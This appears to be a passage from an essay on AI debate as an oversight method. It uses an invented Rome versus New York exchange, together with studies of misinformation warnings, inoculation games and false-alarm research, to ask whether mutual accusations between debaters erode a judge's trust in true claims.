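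Warnings do not weaken the evidence that the debaters present. Kovařík and Carey describe how a judge who reasons correctly combines independent pieces of evidence, which amounts to multiplying the odds by each piece's likelihood ratio. Suppose the Rome judge, who starts with odds of 3 to 7, thinks A would be 50 times more likely to produce those latitudes if Rome were further north. The odds become 150 to 7, or about 96% for Rome. If both debaters then warn, independently and at the same rates, the warnings' combined likelihood ratio is 1, so the judge stays at 96%.

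This is better for A than leaving B's accusation unanswered. If only B had warned, and its warning had the ratio of 21 from the first example, the judge's confidence in A would have dropped to about 51%. An honest debater therefore has a good reason to warn too, even though neither warning is then informative.

Mutual warnings can't take an ideal judge from 96% back to 30%. A judge who falls back to 30% has discarded the latitudes along with the accusations, which the probabilities don't justify. Any such loss must come from how real judges react to warnings.

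## Do misinformation warnings lower belief in true claims?

Social media companies have warned users about false news since 2016, and researchers have measured how such warnings affect belief in true news. Their experiments are the closest evidence on spillover in AI debate, although none involved a debate. General messages about misinformation sometimes slightly lower belief in true claims, while tags on particular false headlines don't seem to. Warnings about accurate reports lower belief more, and they most closely resemble a dishonest debater accusing an honest one.

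### General warnings and tags on headlines

Facebook has used both specific and general warnings. In December 2016 it began putting "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and in April 2017 it showed users a list of tips for spotting false news. In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues compared the two approaches for *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2019), using 2,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

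Most participants saw nine political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, without the names of the outlets. Three were true, including one saying that Donald Trump had ordered airstrikes in Syria after a chemical attack. The other six came from websites that invent stories for profit. Half of these favoured Trump, such as one claiming he had sent his own plane to fetch 200 stranded marines, and half made him look bad, such as one claiming he had plagiarised his inaugural speech from *Bee Movie*. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

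Before seeing the headlines, about half of these participants read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips, and the rest saw a similar image with harmless instructions. The researchers also varied the tags on the six false headlines. Some people saw no tags, some saw "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under four of the headlines, and some saw "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" under four. Combining the general warning and tag conditions produced six groups of roughly 400 to 470 people. A seventh group of 433 rated the claims without seeing any headlines or warnings.

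The table shows how far each warning moved the average rating, compared with people who saw neither a general warning nor tags.

| What people saw | Tagged false headlines | Untagged false headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, no tags | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

All the decreases are statistically significant, but the four small increases could be due to chance. Without a warning, people rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. This dropped to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag.

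Only the general warning lowered belief in true headlines. The fact-check tags had no detectable effect on that belief, and the margins of error suggest that any undetected loss was no bigger than about 0.05 points.

The general warning's effect was also small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it may not have lowered belief in true headlines more than in false ones, since the gap between −0.12 and −0.08 could be chance. The effect may also depend on what else people see. The −0.12 comes from people who saw no tags. The study's estimates add up to a change in belief in true headlines of only −0.03 among people who also saw "Disputed" tags, and +0.02 among those who also saw "Rated false" tags. Perhaps the tags gave people specific headlines to suspect. But only the "Rated false" result is statistically significant, and it may not hold up in another sample.

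In the invented exchange about Rome and New York, B's "Be careful with A" resembles the general warning, and A's complaint about the snow resembles a tag. If judges react as these participants did, A can attack the snow argument without making them doubt A's own claims about latitude. Vague accusations are riskier because they may slightly lower the credibility of every claim in the debate, including the accuser's.

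The tags worked about as well with the general warning as without it. A "Disputed" tag lowered belief by 0.24 points without the warning and 0.20 with it, and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34 and 0.31. So a judge who has heard that the whole debate is full of manipulation might still respond to a specific objection. But these participants had read only one earlier warning, and it was fair, whereas a debate judge may have heard dozens of unfair ones.

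The experiment is less informative about unfamiliar claims. The true headlines were recent, well-publicised news, and 74% of ratings for the Syria story were "very accurate". People who already know about an event have little reason to stop believing it happened, whereas a debate judge often meets a claim for the first time in the debate. Every tag was correct, so the experiment didn't test the effect of attaching a warning to a true claim.

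### False warnings about an accurate report

Clayton and colleagues suggest two reasons why belief in true headlines fell. The warning may have made people think about misleading content online and trust all online content less. Or it may have produced a "tainted truth" effect, which psychologists first described in eyewitnesses. Witnesses warned that they may have picked up misinformation tend to overcorrect and identify fewer true details than unwarned witnesses.

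In April 2017, researchers tested this effect on political news with 434 American adults. Participants watched a four-minute recording of three members of Congress giving short speeches on healthcare, a United Nations resolution and the New York subway. After answering 22 unrelated questions, they read an invented news article about the speeches. One version gave 20 accurate details, a second got 11 of them wrong, and a third was too vague to include any of them. About half of the readers of each version then saw a notice, with the word "warning" in red, that some of the information in the article was inaccurate, which was a false alarm for readers of the accurate version.

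Everyone then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the recording. Readers of the vague article got 59% right. Accurate details raised scores to between 72% and 76%, and a warning afterwards lowered them to between 68% and 70%. Among readers of the fully accurate article, the false warning lowered scores by about 8 percentage points on nine of the questions and 5 on the other eleven, which is between a third and a half of what the article had added.

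The evidence for this memory loss is not strong. Only the 8-point drop is statistically significant on its own, and neither drop is reliably different from the change among readers of the vague article, who had nothing to discard. The direction of the drops does agree with the research on eyewitnesses. Some of the lost answers went to the option "none of the answers are correct", which readers of the accurate article chose on about 7% of questions without the warning and 15% with it. So part of the false alarm's effect was to create doubt rather than false belief.

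The warning had a clearer effect on the article's reputation. Participants rated how well 11 adjectives, including "trustworthy" and "biased", described the article, on a five-point scale. The warning, a one-sentence accusation, lowered the vague article's score by 0.59 points. That is roughly the effect of getting 11 of the 20 details wrong, which lowered an article's score by 0.43 points when there was no warning. The warning's effect on the other two versions was not reliably different, so participants seem to have marked down the accurate article about as much as the inaccurate one. Ratings of the recording itself didn't change, so the suspicion stayed with the source that the warning was about.

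The same warning helped a little when the article was inaccurate. Readers repeated the article's errors on 25% of the relevant questions, compared with 33% without the warning. The warning also raised their share of correct answers from 46% to 52%, still below the 59% among people who read the vague article.

In the invented exchange, A corresponds to the accurate article and B's "Be careful with A" to the false alarm. The warning would probably lower the judge's opinion of A more than the judge's belief in the particular latitudes. A judge with an atlas can check the latitudes without trusting A, but a judge without an atlas has to rely mainly on A's reputation.

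Unlike this judge, the people in the experiment had watched the speeches and could compare the article with what they remembered, so the effect could be larger in a debate. On the other hand, their warning came from the experimenters, who had no obvious reason to lie and would have known whether the article was accurate. The judge may trust B's warning less, knowing that B wants to win.

### What readers infer when there is no warning

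Warnings can also change how much people believe claims that don't carry one. On a site that tags false headlines, fact-checkers may have approved an untagged headline or may never have looked at it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues argue in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that some readers will assume the fact-checkers approved it, and will believe it more than if the site had no tags.

Their explanation is Bayesian, which means that it follows from the rules for updating probabilities and doesn't require the reader to be biased or careless. The reader has a prior that the headline is true, and beliefs about how often fact-checkers check a headline and how often they get it wrong. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose fact-checkers check a fraction q of headlines and make a mistake on a fraction e of those. A true headline gets a tag only if they check it and wrongly reject it,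 so it stays untagged with probability 1 − qe. A false headline gets a tag if they check it and correctly reject it, so it stays untagged with probability 1 − q(1 − e). The likelihood ratio in favour of an untagged headline being true is therefore:

(1 − qe) / [1 − q(1 − e)]

A true headline is more likely than a false one to carry no warning whenever the fact-checkers are right more often than they are wrong. If they check half of all headlines and make mistakes on 10% of those, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, which takes a reader who sees no warning from 50% to 63% belief in the headline. If they check only one headline in ten, the ratio is about 1.09 and the reader goes from 50% to 52%. An opponent's silence counted in favour of a speaker for the same reason in the model with two warning rates.

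In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. One group saw no tags, while the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without tags. In the other group, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines, which never carried a tag, averaged 0.530 in the group without tags and 0.542 in the other.

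The gain for an untagged headline was about a third of the loss for a tagged one. On the four-point scale that Clayton and colleagues used, that gain is about 0.03, in line with the small rises in their table. Their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size, so the two studies are compatible. Both suggest that specific warnings about false claims leave belief in true claims roughly unchanged or raise it slightly.

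The second experiment used a plainer warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each story. The stamps reduced willingness to share stamped false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but raised it to 36.2% for unstamped ones. Of the participants who saw stamps, 38% said they thought unstamped headlines had passed a check.

Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. The gain for unstamped headlines disappeared, as the model predicts, but it also reversed, which the model can't account for. People were willing to share 35% of the unstamped true headlines, compared with about 41% of true headlines in the group that saw no stamps.

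Tagging some false headlines makes the untagged ones slightly more believable, so tagging only a few could do more harm than good. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would raise average belief in false news if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of false headlines. Based on their effect sizes for accuracy ratings, however, the break-even point is closer to a quarter, since a drop of 0.032 on a quarter of the headlines roughly balances a rise of 0.011 on the rest.

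A debate judge has more reason than a Facebook user to treat silence as approval, because the fact-checker is the opposing debater, who reads everything and gains from finding a mistake. Suppose B had also claimed that New York is level with Paris, which is false, and A had spent its limited space on the snow. If the judge thinks A would challenge 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, A's silence multiplies the judge's odds that the Paris claim is true by nine. That update would be a mistake if A was only saving space. Irving and colleagues want debaters to win by refuting a single point, which only works if judges don't count every unanswered point as a concession.

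This problem arises when debaters warn about some claims and not others. If each dismisses everything the other writes, every claim has a warning, so none can benefit from lacking one. The reversal in the second experiment suggests a different problem for debates in which a program marks quotations as verified, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. A sound claim that the program cannot mark, such as a latitude from an atlas, may look weaker beside marked claims.

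### Fact-checks, tips and news about misinformation

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested a wider range of messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, and everyone then rated several true and false claims. The posts came in six versions. Two were fact-checks, one focused on the politician or outlet behind a false claim and the other on the claim itself. Two gave tips, one for spotting fake news and the other for spotting bias. The last two were news reports about misinformation, one of which added that it is less widespread than people tend to think.

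The table gives the changes in rating points for the United States and Poland, relative to a control group. A dash marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Post | US: belief in false claims | US: doubt about true claims | Poland: belief in false claims | Poland: doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check emphasising the speaker | −0.35 | +0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check emphasising the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | +0.16 |
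| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | +0.10 | – | +0.16 |
| News report with context | −0.27 | +0.13 | – | +0.14 |
| News report without context | −0.14 | +0.13 | – | +0.13 |

Most of the posts made people in these two countries more doubtful of true claims. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant, although the estimates were in similar directions. Hoes and colleagues suggest their Hong Kong sample may have been too young to need the advice, as only 9% were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries. They also consider whether settled political opinions in Hong Kong might explain the lack of significant effects.

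The tips for spotting fake news, which most resemble the general warning in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, were the only post that didn't reliably raise doubt about true claims in any country. The fact-checks, which most resemble the tags, each raised doubt in one country. This doesn't fit the earlier finding that general warnings lower belief in true claims and specific ones don't, perhaps because a tag sits under the headline it concerns, whereas these participants read a whole post about a falsehood and later rated other claims. A fact-check in that form may also remind people that public figures say false things.

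One fact-check emphasised the speaker and the other the claim, a choice debaters also face when deciding what to attack. The speaker-centred version raised doubt about true claims in the United States but not in Poland, while the claim-centred version did so in Poland but not in the United States. Hoes and colleagues had expected the claim-centred version to do less damage, and the results don't support this. The results also don't show that the two versions are equivalent, since more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the differences between versions. The results were the same among those who passed.

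The tips for spotting bias come closest to an accusation of manipulation, because they asked people to think about the motives behind a story and how it was framed. In both countries, they raised doubt about true claims but didn't reliably lower belief in false ones. If debaters' warnings had the same effect, a judge who learned to look for slanted framing would trust A's true claim about latitudes less, but would trust B's false claim about snow as much as before. The bias tips and the fake-news tips didn't differ reliably, so the comparison between them is weak evidence.

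Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small rise in doubt matters, since people see far more reliable news than misinformation. Only the fact-checks in the United States widened the gap between ratings of true claims and ratings of false ones, and in Poland the news report without context narrowed it. The balance of true and false claims is harder to judge in a debate, because one debater always defends a wrong answer but may do so largely with true statements, as B does with the snow.

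Only the Americans took a follow-up survey, and all the effects had disappeared among them one week later. This is reassuring for social media companies, but a debate judge usually decides within minutes of reading the accusations.

### Carrying the results over to a debate

A debate judge compares two sides instead of rating headlines one at a time, and one side may depend on the judge's trust more than the other. A's case rests on two numbers that the judge can't confirm from memory, while B's rests on the snow in New York, which the judge already knows about. General distrust would therefore hurt A more, even though A is right.

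A rough calculation shows how much distrust it would take to change the verdict. Take the ideal judge who was 96% sure of Rome after reading A's latitudes, and suppose the accusations convince this judge that there is some probability, u, that A would produce convincing latitudes whichever city was further north. If A is that sort of debater, the figures are worthless as evidence. If not, they keep their full weight. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to:

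1 / [u + (1 − u)/50]

| Probability that A would invent the figures (u) | Likelihood ratio | Judge's probability for Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 96% |
| 5% | 14 | 86% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 66% |
| 42% | 2.3 | 50% |

Slight suspicion greatly lowers the judge's confidence, but the judge switches to New York only when suspicion reaches about 42%. After the general warning, belief in true headlines fell by 0.12 points, or 4% of the length of the scale. That fall is not the same quantity as u, but if spillover in a debate is of similar size, it would make this judge less sure without changing the verdict. With weaker evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of only 3 for the latitudes, a suspicion of about 14% would be enough to change the verdict.

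Unlike a debater, Snopes, PolitiFact and the researchers had nothing to gain from being believed, so judges may discount an opponent's warnings more. Some of the evidence, though, suggests that people act on warnings from sources they don't much trust. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, Trump's supporters trusted fact-checkers about half a point less than his opponents did on a four-point scale, yet the tags lowered both groups' belief in pro-Trump headlines by about the same amount. On anti-Trump headlines, the "Rated false" tag moved his supporters less than his opponents. Pennycook and colleagues also found that tags worked about twice as well on false headlines that suited a participant's politics as on those that didn't. But these experiments didn't test how people respond when they know the warner wins if they believe the warning, which is different from distrusting a fact-checker.

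The experiments also didn't include replies to the warnings. In the invented exchange, A answers B's accusation by pointing to an atlas, which might repair A's credibility. But a reply might also leave the judge believing that both debaters are liars, particularly if it is only another accusation. The experiment with the accurate news article could be adapted to test this by adding a second article that contradicts the first, then comparing readers who see no warnings, a warning from one author about the other, or warnings from both.

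## Do warnings make people more discerning or only more suspicious?

Besides short warning labels, psychologists have tried teaching people the techniques that manipulative writers use, so that they can spot them in claims nobody has checked yet. If this works, a debater who explained its opponent's tricks could make the judge better at telling true claims from false ones. Some researchers find that the training improves sensitivity, while others find that it only lowers the criterion, which means that people reject more of both true and false claims.

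### Where people start

The dispute matters more if people are already too suspicious, and on average they seem to be, slightly. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 people rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. On average, people rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, and they rated it as more accurate in 298 of the 303 results. But their errors were 0.32 standard deviations larger on true news than on false news. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), their average rating was 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news, which is off by 0.36 for false news and 0.40 for true news.

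The evidence for excess doubt is weaker than the evidence that people can tell true news from false. Excess doubt appeared in only 203 of the 303 results, and its size depended on the response scale. Studies with a four-point scale found a bias of about 0.51 standard deviations, whereas studies with a seven-point scale found almost none. Pfänder and Altay still conclude that there is more to gain by getting people to accept true news than by getting them to reject false news. A warning that only makes people more suspicious works against that goal.

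### What the games changed

*Bad News* is a free browser game in which the player builds a following by publishing fake news. It takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Researchers tested these games by asking people to rate news items before and after playing, and mostly reported that belief in false items fell.

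Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies to see how ratings of true items changed as well. The formulas for d′ and c need yes-or-no answers, but participants had used a seven-point scale. So for each point on the scale, they calculated the shares of true and false items rated at least that high. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination. The AUC equals the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The reader from the first section, who rejected 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, would score about 0.78.

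They measured suspicion on a separate scale, from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean people are more reluctant to call anything true. The table gives both measures for the people who played a game. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Game and test | People | AUC before | AUC after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91* | −0.09 | 0.04* |
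| *Bad News*, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24* |
| *Bad News*, harder set of items | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36* |
| *Bad News*, easier set of items | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, first long-term experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14* |
| *Bad News*, second long-term experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20* |
| *Go Viral!*, first study | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90* | 0.03 | 0.13* |
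| *Go Viral!*, second study | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89* | 0.05 | 0.21* |

Suspicion rose significantly in seven of the eight tests, and discrimination rose significantly in three. In the second *Go Viral!* study, the control group's AUC also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, although its members hadn't played the game.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham trace the improvement in the largest test to its true items. There were only two, that Donald Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain was due to leave the European Union in 2019, and both had been widely reported. Players gave them an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game. As with the well-publicised headlines in the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, belief in such stories had little room to fall, so a general loss of trust would lower ratings only for the false items and look like better judgement. When another study used more obscure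 true items, such as a report that Super Bowl television ratings had hit a ten-year low, players became more suspicious and their AUC hardly changed. The harder and easier sets in the table show the same contrast within one study.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) independently repeated the comparison with Tetris, using more true items. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria ran parallel experiments on 353 psychology students, each of whom rated 24 false and 8 true tweets. The game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. One team found a larger drop for false tweets, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). Across all four experiments, the data favoured no effect on discrimination over an effect by about eight to one.

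### Two larger analyses that disagree

Supporters of the games responded with a much larger dataset. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos improved discrimination without making participants more sceptical in general. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, helped develop *Bad News*, and another co-author, Stephan Lewandowsky, is a leading advocate of this kind of training.

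In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford says all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. He praises the analysis for its preregistration and its open data and code, and says it moved him back towards thinking the training works. But he worries that the experiments may share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, in which case 33 experiments would be little better evidence than one.

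The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This method uses shared control groups to compare interventions that no single experiment tested side by side. Media literacy training, training in manipulation techniques and writing letters to elders all made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true information from false. Reminders to think about accuracy changed neither. Paying people made them better at telling true from false without making them more suspicious.

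A further analysis in this preprint found that training improved discrimination after three to four weeks, although people were also more suspicious by then. It's unclear why the effect would take weeks to appear, and a gain found only in a secondary analysis may be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. In the table, the AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in seven of the eight tests. In the five control groups that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed, it hardly changed on average. An improvement of 0.02 would be too small to detect in most of the smaller tests. In the group of 96, for example, the change would have had to reach roughly 0.04 to be distinguishable from chance. A dataset of 37,025 people could reveal a much smaller effect, so the games may well improve discrimination a little.

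Suspicion rose in nearly every row of the table, but the larger analysis found no rise. The choice of methods might explain the difference, though sample size can't. Simchon and colleagues included videos, which none of the five earlier studies tested, and a video that explains a technique may leave people less cynical than a game in which they spend 15 minutes as a fake-news publisher. The network meta-analysis mixed training in manipulation techniques with quite different methods. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that changes only the experiments or only the analysis.

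The method of analysis explains why early studies of the games looked so successful. Many researchers measure discernment as the gap between average ratings of true and false items, and suspicion alone can change this gap. Suppose a reader rejects 30% of false claims and 5% of true ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. If a warning lowers the reader's criterion without affecting sensitivity, the rates could rise to 60% and 20%, widening the gap to 40 points. An even lower criterion could raise them to 90% and 57%, narrowing the gap to 33 points. Sensitivity is about 1.1 in all three cases. But this doesn't explain the present dispute, because all three reanalyses used signal detection theory.

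The choice of test items probably matters more. In the early tests of *Bad News*, the researchers wrote false items to illustrate the techniques the game teaches, and took the true items from real news. A player who had learned to recognise a conspiracy theory could therefore pick out some false items without knowing the facts. That skill is useful, but only where false claims use the techniques more than true claims do.

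Van der Linden has an obvious stake in the success of a game he helped create. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declare no conflict of interest, but they didn't preregister their analysis, and critics can also become attached to their conclusions. Results from people outside both groups are therefore especially useful.

Pfänder and Altay are preparing such a result. Their plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), registered before they analysed any data, is to collect the individual ratings from many experiments, estimate the change in d′ and c in each, and then combine the estimates. Slides from June 2025, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, list 13 experiments so far. None tests a game, and most test labels, banners or media literacy lessons, which are closer to the warnings a debater might give. However, three literacy experiments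 supply nearly two-thirds of the 18,654 participants. The slides conclude that it is "not (yet) clear" whether such methods help people discriminate or only make them more sceptical. No final results seem to have appeared by October 2026.

### Teaching the techniques with a caveat

A newer experiment tried to prevent the extra suspicion. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and grouped the strategies into 13 types, such as appeals to authority and to fear. They then ran a preregistered trial with 749 American adults and taught some of them these types. One group also read a reminder that a claim can use a persuasion strategy and still be true. Everyone rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones, and an AI model had written all the false ones.

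On a seven-point scale, the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider in the group given both the lesson and the reminder than in the group given no lesson. That difference could be due to chance. The group given both also had a higher AUC (0.80, compared with 0.76), but this secondary result was only just significant before any correction for the number of comparisons. The difference in the gap came almost entirely from claims on topics that participants called unfamiliar, where it was 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups.

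This is the best evidence that people can learn about manipulation without losing trust in true claims. It doesn't show that the reminder was responsible, because people who had the lesson without it didn't lose trust either. The benefit was small. In the two groups with a lesson, 85% of people finished the experiment, against 92% in the others, so those who remained may have been more motivated. Participants also rated their familiarity after the lesson, which could have affected their answers.

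### Claims that people don't want to believe

The studies so far treat suspicion as one quantity, but people don't apply it evenly. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on judgements of truth: sensitivity; the overall threshold for calling something true; and myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that agree with one's views and reject claims that don't. An earlier paper by three of the same authors, *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argues that an intervention should target whichever factor is causing the mistakes.

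Across the 31 samples in Pfänder and Altay's data, people told true from false news about equally well whether or not it suited their politics. But they were far more sceptical of news that didn't suit them, by 0.78 standard deviations, and showed no reliable bias towards either doubt or belief on news that did.

In a debate, this could make a warning that applies equally to both sides hurt one of them more. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of about 1.1 for all claims, but rejects 20% of true claims that fit their views and 40% of true claims that contradict them. If a warning lowers the judge's criterion by as much as the one in the first section did, those rates rise to about a third and 57%. In the invented exchange, A's latitudes are a true claim that contradicts the views of a judge who thinks New York is farther north.

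A judge with myside bias counts their prior twice. If they start at 30% for Rome, they underrate the latitudes because the latitudes favour Rome. An ideal judge with the same prior also needs strong evidence to change their mind, but gives the latitudes their full weight.

### What each answer would mean for a debate

Suppose that in a simple debate each debater makes one decisive claim, only one of the claims is true, and the judge sides with whichever seems more believable. If the judge tells true claims from false ones as well as a participant in these experiments, the share of correct verdicts will equal the AUC.

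If the critics are right, explaining manipulation techniques to this judge makes both claims less believable but doesn't change which one the judge finds more believable. Warnings do harm when suspicion falls unevenly, as it does with myside bias, when one side depends more on the judge's trust, or when the judge must be convinced before acting and may reject both answers. In these cases, mutual warnings would hurt an honest debater whose case is unfamiliar or unwelcome, and that debater would do better to point out one checkable error than to lecture the judge on manipulation. Language models may react the same way, since *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that most interventions changed their suspicion more than their discrimination.

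If the supporters are right, a debater who explains a trick teaches the judge a skill as well as making an accusation. After A explains that snowfall depends on more than latitude, the judge can apply the point to any other argument from climate, including one of A's. The skill would be useful even if both debaters warned in every debate, so that a warning by itself was no evidence. The gains would be modest, though. The 0.02 rise in AUC in the table means two more correct verdicts in a hundred, and the rise from 0.76 to 0.80 in the experiment by Guo and colleagues means four more.

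Even these gains depend on the dishonest debater using manipulative techniques more often than the honest one. Two copies of one model, both trained to win, may write in much the same style. If both used a technique equally often, the judge would learn no more from spotting it than from a bare warning that both sides give.

*Bad News* also teaches that discrediting an opponent is a manipulation technique. A judge who had played the game might count every accusation against the debater who made it. This would discourage false accusations, but it would also punish an honest debater who exposed real manipulation. If both debaters made accusations, the judge would have reason to think both were manipulative.

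The finding about payment suggests rewarding judges for correct verdicts instead of teaching them what to suspect. Developers could do this whenever they know the right answer, as in test debates. In the Rome debate, a judge paid for a correct verdict would have a reason to look at an atlas, whatever the debaters said about each other.

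## Do people stop responding to alarms that are often false?

In most misinformation experiments, researchers gave people one warning and measured its effect soon afterwards. A cry-wolf effect takes longer to develop, because people have to hear several warnings before they can conclude that many are false. The closest evidence comes from studies of alarms about tornadoes, icy roads and aircraft on converging paths. People sometimes respond less to alarms that have often been false, but the effect is less consistent than in the fable. Most people in these studies could find out whether an alarm had been false, which a debate judge usually can't.

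### Tornado warnings

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz investigated what he called the false alarm effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He considered how the effect depends on the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm can restore a warning's credibility. The effect still features in guidance on disaster warnings, such as UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), which lists a high false-alarm ratio among the things that make people less likely to act over time. This ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false. (The false-alarm rate in signal detection theory is different, since it is a share of the true claims.)

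About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the analysis. The study didn't measure how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that more people died because they had stopped heeding them.

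Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. Forecasters therefore couldn't expect to save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning (their criterion, in signal detection terms), so they give fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Their skill, or sensitivity, has not changed.

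Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign that false alarms made people complacent. They surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern states and compared the answers with weather records. In the average participant's county, 87% to 88% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false alarms, but participants put the figure at 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with their own county's false alarm rate. Neither that rate nor the number of warnings in the county predicted whether people had taken action after a warning, such as collecting supplies or going to a safe place.

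People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted. The odds rose by about 0.8% with each extra percentage point in their estimate, so the odds were roughly 38% higher for someone who guessed 60% than for someone who guessed 20%. This may be because acting makes a false alarm memorable, as when a family spends an hour in a cupboard and no tornado comes.

The survey relied on self-reports. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% expected to second-guess it. But when Lim and colleagues asked people why they hadn't acted on a past warning, 21% said they had learned from earlier experience that they were not in danger, which might be a cry-wolf effect.

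Other surveys conflict with this one. Lim and colleagues cite a national survey of 804 people in which those living in counties with more false alarms took less protective action. As in the newer survey, respondents' estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not track the actual ratio. If that result is right, false alarms can weaken people's responses even when they don't know how often the alarms have been wrong.

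Tornado warnings also come from forecasters who want to protect people. When a tornado didn't arrive, participants mostly felt relieved and grateful, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning. A judge would probably be less forgiving of a false alarm from a debater who could win by raising it.

### Icy roads and aircraft

Laboratory studies can vary the false-alarm ratio while keeping everything else the same. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads to prevent ice, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. Lim and colleagues count the results as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective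 If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports that people were more willing to trust and follow warnings that gave a probability.

Professionals may also keep responding to alarms that are often false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert and no slower to respond to it, and aircraft were no more likely to come closer together than allowed.

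Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they had already seen the problem on their screens. They could look at the aircraft, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the alert. Similarly, a judge with an atlas can check A's latitudes when B calls them a trick.

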